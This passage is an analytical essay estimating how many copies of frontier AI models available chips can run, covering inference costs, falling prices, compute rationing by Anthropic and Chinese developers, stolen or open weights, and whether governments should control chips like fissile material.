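The estimate for 10²⁶ operations may be somewhat high. It assumes that the chips do as many useful operations per second when running the model as when training it, but they usually do fewer when running it because they spend more time waiting for data from memory.

### Ord's argument about longer reasoning

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that did better on hard problems when it produced more reasoning before answering. Ord pointed out that the extra reasoning would reduce the number of copies the same chips could run. If each task took 100 times as much inference compute, the chips could run only 1 percent as many copies. He was responding to an earlier version of Amodei's claim about millions of copies, but the argument applies equally to Karnofsky's claim.

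Using more inference compute for each task reduces the number of copies a developer can run, but buying more chips to train a larger model increases it. Suppose a developer wants the improvement that ten times as much training compute would bring. If it buys ten times as many chips and trains a larger model, each copy will need about three times as much compute to run, so the developer can run about three times as many copies. If it keeps the old model and uses more inference compute instead, Ord's rule of thumb implies that each task will need about 27 times as much, so the developer can run only one twenty-seventh as many copies. The two methods give about the same ability, but the number of copies differs by a factor of about 85.

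Ord also thought that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than human workers earn. If so, nobody could use them in the way Karnofsky had imagined, to make quick profits and rent more chips. Researchers would have time to study them, and governments to see what the systems could do, before they became common.

But developers don't have to use extra reasoning on everything. A copy might need 1,000 times the usual amount of reasoning for a hard mathematics problem and no extra for a simple letter. Extra reasoning helps most with long tasks and tasks with checkable answers, so how much the number of copies falls depends on the work they do.

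Ord describes how developers could avoid most of the fall in the number of copies. They can let a model reason at length during training, then train a new version to reach the same answers directly. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. The program's neural network learned to predict the moves that a long search would find, and the search then used the improved network to find better moves. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search, and far better than any human with it. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. If it does, a developer could do most of the reasoning once, during training, and still run many copies.

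### Chips shipped by the end of 2027

The most recent estimate of the total number of copies is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips factories could produce. They then multiplied that total by the number of AI agents each chip could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent.

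For the most capable models, this estimate gave 33 to 171 million agents at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million people in office and other knowledge work. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which is 11 to 58 times as many. The choice of model therefore changes this estimate far more than the choice of bomb design changes estimates of North Korea's arsenal, which differ by a factor of about two.

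Chips that factories have shipped may not be running yet. The largest data centres take about two years to build, which is about as long as the time between the decision to build Hanford's H reactor and its start-up.

The totals also overstate what any single developer could run. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If one of them had a tenth of the total, it could run 3 to 17 million agents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, and the leading developers could control a much larger share of it within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

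There may not be enough paying work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand would then limit how many agents run, and many chips would sit idle or bring in less revenue.

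Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026 suggests the opposite. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand, for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, seemed to be growing about tenfold. It also estimated that if every software engineer who used AI daily matched the heavy use at Apple and Meta, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The chips of late 2025 could produce 6 billion in the middle row of the earlier table, so at these growth rates demand would overtake supply between a few months and about three years later.

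The May forecast measures growth in demand for tokens, and the October forecast measures growth in revenue. If prices fall, the number of tokens people want can grow tenfold while their spending grows fivefold. The May figures also mix tokens from large and small models, and the October figures are based on constant prices, which seem unlikely.

Supply has since grown faster than the May estimate suggested, at least for long tasks. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that rates chips by processing speed, memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while processing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

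### Falling prices

The same chips can also run more copies each year because developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that this cost had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) describe in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* how they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

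*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the example of a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent at a cost of about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in less than 18 months. This is an extreme case, since a fall of 13-fold a year comes to only about 47-fold over 18 months. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues 2025), found a slower but still rapid fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

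Cheaper chips account for part of the 13-fold fall. Chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, and removing that leaves a factor of about nine. If profit margins have stayed the same, a given set of chips can do about nine times as much work each year as the year before, at a fixed level of performance. Better bomb designs likewise let the United States make more bombs from plutonium it already had, but they cut the amount in each bomb by only about 40 percent in three years.

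Buyers may not see such a large saving. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the prices of more than 3,200 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, they roughly halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price of each token. Ord had predicted this effect. Zhu's adjustment for quality is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have appeared in the models' training data changed the annual rate by an amount equal to two-thirds of the whole decline.

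Roodman's figure is the better guide to how many copies of a model with last year's abilities a developer could run this year. But Zhu's result suggests that a developer that always switches to its most capable model may end up with no more copies than before, because longer reasoning uses up the savings.

### How chips differ from plutonium

A nuclear test destroys the material in the device, so a state that has just carried out its first test may have no second bomb. A developer that has just trained its first frontier model still has the chips and can start running copies on them immediately. If the chips in the earlier example took 100 days to do 10²⁶ operations, they could do the work of 360,000 to 3.6 million people over the next 100 days.

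The developer may not want to use all its chips to run copies, because it also needs chips to train its next model and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that these used more than half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. If running copies became urgent, the developer could stop a training run and quickly switch those chips to running copies.

Running a model doesn't use up the chips. A state can explode each bomb only once, but a copy of a model that finishes one task can start another, and the chips will go on producing tokens until they fail or become too expensive to run. In this respect, chips are more like the reactors that produce plutonium than like the plutonium itself.

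A reactor's plutonium accumulates, but a developer can't save up running copies of a model, because the tokens an idle chip could have produced are lost. The number of copies it can run depends on the chips it has access to at that moment. After the Windscale fire of 1957, Britain still had all the bombs it had made from the reactors' plutonium. A developer that lost its data centres would still have the model's weights if it had stored them elsewhere, but it couldn't run any copies until it found other chips.

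## Frontier AI models with few chips behind them: rationed, open and stolen

One rack of 72 Nvidia chips can run roughly 300 copies of a trillion-weight AI model on long tasks, or 12,000 on short ones. A million copies would need between 84 and 3,360 racks. A group that downloads or steals a strong model could make some use of it with very little hardware, but few organisations could run it on the scale of a workforce. In 2026 even companies that had trained their own leading models rationed them, some because of what the models could do and some because they lacked chips.

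### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. In the accompanying safety report, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of previously unknown ones. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

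The Glasswing announcement does not mention a shortage of chips, but Anthropic had been thinking about the cost of serving the model. In March a data leak exposed draft blog posts about it, which Anthropic never published. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores* reported that one draft called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was trying to make it much more efficient before any general release. When Fortune (2026) asked about the drafts, the company confirmed that it was testing a new model and said it was being deliberate about the release because of the model's abilities. The quoted drafts don't show that cost was a reason for the April limit.

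It is very unlikely that a shortage of chips forced Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, and offered the participants up to $100 million of free use. If they had used all of it on written tokens, they would have had 800 billion, enough for about 700 copies to write continuously for a year at 35 tokens a second. A trillion-weight model would need two or three racks to run that many copies. Even if Mythos Preview needed twenty times as many racks, they would have been less than 1 percent of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at 1 million H100-equivalents or more. Serving the general public would have taken far more computing power than serving the participants.

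On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems check each request and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic said these safeguards were now strong enough for a general release. The new model's price per token was 60 percent lower than Mythos Preview's. This fits the leaked draft's aim, but Anthropic may have cut the price without cutting its costs.

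Capacity affected the terms of the June release, by Anthropic's own account. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers were to have access at no extra cost only until 22 June, and Anthropic would restore it to their plans when it had "sufficient capacity". But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

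From 20 July Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans, but subscribers could use only half of their usage limits on it. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had forced this change. The 50 percent cap was still in place after the summer, according to Anthropic's help page *Claude Fable 5 on your plan*, which was updated for the later Fable 5.2. The page also still excludes Fable models from the Pro plan's normal allowance.

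### Chinese developers turn customers away

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within three days. In a statement reported in TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026), the company said requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its computing cluster close to its maximum. It reserved its remaining capacity for existing subscribers. PYMNTS also reported the halt in *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*.

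A popular launch can overwhelm any company for a week or two, so this episode alone is weak evidence of a lasting shortage. DeepSeek's experience is better evidence. When it launched its V4 models in April, it said the larger V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo News (2026). DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. American export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can make.

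In November DeepSeek was still short of computing power. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* reported that many users of the company's free service complained of new daily limits, which some had reached in under two hours. The problem extended beyond free users and beyond DeepSeek. In April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described major Chinese developers and cloud companies slowing their services, restricting access and raising prices.

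Z.ai, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, seems to have partly worked around the shortage. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and cut its cost per token by 80 percent during the year. The chips' main weakness was memory, which held too little data and moved it too slowly. Z.ai's engineers wrote software that makes up for the slow data transfer with extra calculation and for the limited storage with extra communication, and tripled what the same hardware could do.

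In an anonymous trial of a small new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai's chips handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 120 million a second. Most of these were presumably text that the model read. If it read 25 tokens for each one it wrote, as is typical of AI programming tools, Z.ai was running the equivalent of about 130,000 copies at 35 tokens a second. If requests were shorter, like the average on OpenRouter, one of the two platforms in the trial, the equivalent was about 400,000 copies. This account of the trial is Z.ai's own, written for investors, and GLM-5.3-Flash is much smaller than the best American models. Still, Z.ai ran a great many copies without access to Nvidia's newest chips. It also roughly doubled its average price per token while its traffic grew fortyfold, which suggests that customers wanted even more.

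Moonshot could also let other companies run its model. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot lets anyone download the weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as a way to turn other companies' computing power into an advantage for Moonshot. A cloud company with more chips than Moonshot could run more copies of Kimi K3 than Moonshot does.

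### From one rack to a million copies

By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's 48,000 or so racks of Blackwell chips could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2.6. Dividing by the number of racks, and by the 35 tokens a second that each user needs, gives the number of copies on one rack:

long tasks: 500 million ÷ 48,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 300 copies

short tasks: 20 billion ÷ 48,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 12,000 copies

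These racks held about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or some 8 million H100-equivalents, which is about 167 per rack.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Copies on one rack | Racks for a million copies | H100-equivalents for a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 12,000 | 84 | 14,000 |
| 25,000 | 3,600 | 280 | 47,000 |
| 128,000 | 300 | 3,360 | 560,000 |

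Twelve thousand copies would fit in one rack's memory. The weights take up half a terabyte and the stored calculations for 12,000 users about 3.4 terabytes, while the older of the two kinds of rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory.

The figure of 300 is probably too low for a copy that stays on one job, because Epoch AI's calculation has the model read all 128,000 tokens from scratch for each request. An agent working through a long task can reuse most of what the chips have already processed. But the calculation also uses Kimi K2.6, which scored only about as well on Epoch AI's index of general ability as GPT-5 had the previous August. The best models of its time were probably larger, so a thief who stole one of them could run fewer copies on each rack.

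A thief could carry half a terabyte of stolen weights on a portable drive. A rival without the weights can also try to copy a model by training another one on its answers, which developers call distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this to Claude, and Fable 5 has safeguards against it. Whoever copies a model in either way still needs chips to run it.

With one rack, whoever copied the model could do the work of roughly 110 to 1,100 programmers, on tasks that a model of GPT-5's standard can manage. A rack generates about 900 million tokens a day on long tasks, and GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a programmer's daily work. Running a million copies on long tasks would take a third of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

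### Renting chips or using a smaller model

A developer can rent chips instead of owning them. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs. Anthropic has agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another.

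OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of what it would cost to rent chips for a million copies. It reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its computing power grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If the average was about 1 million, each H100-equivalent cost some $15,000 for the year. At that rate, running a million copies would cost about $200 million a year on short tasks and $8 billion on long ones. Rents rose by about 30 percent in 2026, and Anthropic seems to be paying xAI a good deal more than OpenAI paid. A rich government or a large company could afford this, if it could find enough unused chips.

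Someone who stole a model would find it harder to rent computing power than an honest customer. The data centre's owner might notice what the thief was running, or a government might order the owner to cut off the thief's access. Britain may have borrowed American plutonium for its early bombs, but the United States could not have switched those bombs off.

Smaller models need fewer chips. DeepSeek (2026) published the weights of both V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The same processors could run perhaps four times as many copies of V4-Flash as of V4-Pro. DeepSeek says V4-Flash does as well as V4-Pro on simple agent tasks, but doesn't claim this for hard ones. Someone short of chips could give most of the work to V4-Flash and keep a few copies of V4-Pro for the difficult parts.

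### When a few copies are enough

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, roughly what ten people work in a year. At 300 copies to a rack, 950 agents would need just over three racks for less than a day, and a model that needed ten times the computing power would take only 32 racks.

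Researchers dispute how much of the credit belongs to the agents. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

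How well others could repeat the result depends partly on who is right in this dispute. If experts told the agents where to look, a group with three racks and no biologists might search for much longer and find nothing. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, so it was too soon to judge the discovery's value.

Mathematics is a clearer case because a proof is either right or wrong. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Its research system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). If the model were the size of Kimi K2.6, four racks would be enough even if the system ran a thousand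 copies of it at once.

Companies rarely announce the runs that found nothing, so successes like these make the search seem to need less computing power than it does. If one run in a hundred succeeds, each proof takes a hundred runs on average. But the group can do those runs one after another on the same four racks, and it needs to find the proof only once.

A hacker may also need only one success. One flaw in a widely used program can give access to thousands of computers, and the attacker doesn't need another copy of the model for each one. A few copies may therefore be enough, just as a few atomic bombs may be enough to deter a government that fears for its capital. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of this kind of danger, so it made sense to control who could use the model. Limiting each user to a few copies would have reduced the danger much less.

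### When a task needs many

Ordinary work is different because each task needs its own tokens. A copy that has answered one customer's complaint still has to read the next one. Doing twice as much of this work takes about twice as many copies, or copies that work twice as fast.

Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate how many racks programmers alone might need. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which would be about 14 million people. Suppose each of them had an assistant that wrote 1 million tokens a day, about what Epoch AI estimates for the average Meta employee. The assistants would need about 1,300 racks if they read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, and nearly 16,000 racks if they read 128,000. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough to buy about 25 million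 written tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million programmers used that many, even the lower figure would rise to about 33,000 racks, more than two-thirds of those in Epoch AI's estimate.

Replacing workers would take more computing power. To do all the work of America's roughly 100 million knowledge workers, a model would have to write 80 to 800 trillion tokens a day, if that work takes as many tokens as GPT-5 needed for programming. The model would need 7,400 to 74,000 racks at the middle rate, and 89,000 or more for long tasks. A thief with a perfect copy of the best model and a hundred racks could do a great deal of harm, but would have far too few racks to replace America's knowledge workers.

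### Should governments treat chips like fissile material?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that governments should know where every high-end AI chip is and stop smugglers from getting them to terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments try to do with plutonium and enriched uranium. Exporters would need licences, and software built into the chips could check their location and disable those that went missing. Like fissile material, advanced chips are physical objects that very few plants can make, so governments have a realistic chance of tracking them.

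*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison. It argues that governments can't keep any input to AI from others the way they can with plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. The few companies that dominate production, such as TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, may lose their lead as Chinese firms catch up. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. And if free models a little behind the best are good enough for most businesses and armies, states will have less reason to collect controlled chips.

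The commentary overstates how different fissile material is by describing plutonium and enriched uranium as specialised minerals that are finite and found in few places. States make both in plants, and North Korea built such plants despite decades of efforts to prevent it. Controls on fissile material have mostly made arsenals slower and more expensive to build, and controls on chips could be useful if they did the same.

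DeepSeek's experience suggests that a shortage of chips limits the scale on which a company can serve its models. DeepSeek had trained a strong model but could not offer the best version widely, which it blamed on a lack of high-end computing power. The commentary's best counterexample is Z.ai, which served enormous traffic after the shortage gave it a reason to turn to Chinese chips and better software. The authors expected this kind of substitution, and think that export controls provide a temporary advantage rather than a permanent barrier.

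Another argument in the commentary is that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because a state either has them or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This argument better supports the other side. The first half is doubtful, because the American arsenal of 1947 was worth much less in a war than the arsenal of 1955. The second half, if right, is a reason to pay attention to chips, since a state with ten times as many can run about ten times as many copies of a model.

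Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang face a harder problem, because some of the worst uses of AI may need very few chips. Their controls are aimed mainly at rogue actors, but a terrorist group looking for one flaw in a power company's software would not need a million copies of a model. To stop it, governments would have to notice a single missing rack among the 48,000 that existed at the end of 2025, or a few dozen chips rented under a false name. Nuclear inspectors have not always been that accurate. Britain's 220 kilograms of unexplained highly enriched uranium equaled about 1 percent of the country's remaining stock.

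Chips are easier to count than metal in a workshop, because each can carry a serial number and transmit its location. Besides chip controls, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted developers to guard their weights much more closely and build in safeguards against misuse. Those two measures probably matter more than chip controls for tasks that need only a few copies of a model, but neither would do much about a capable model whose weights anyone can already download.
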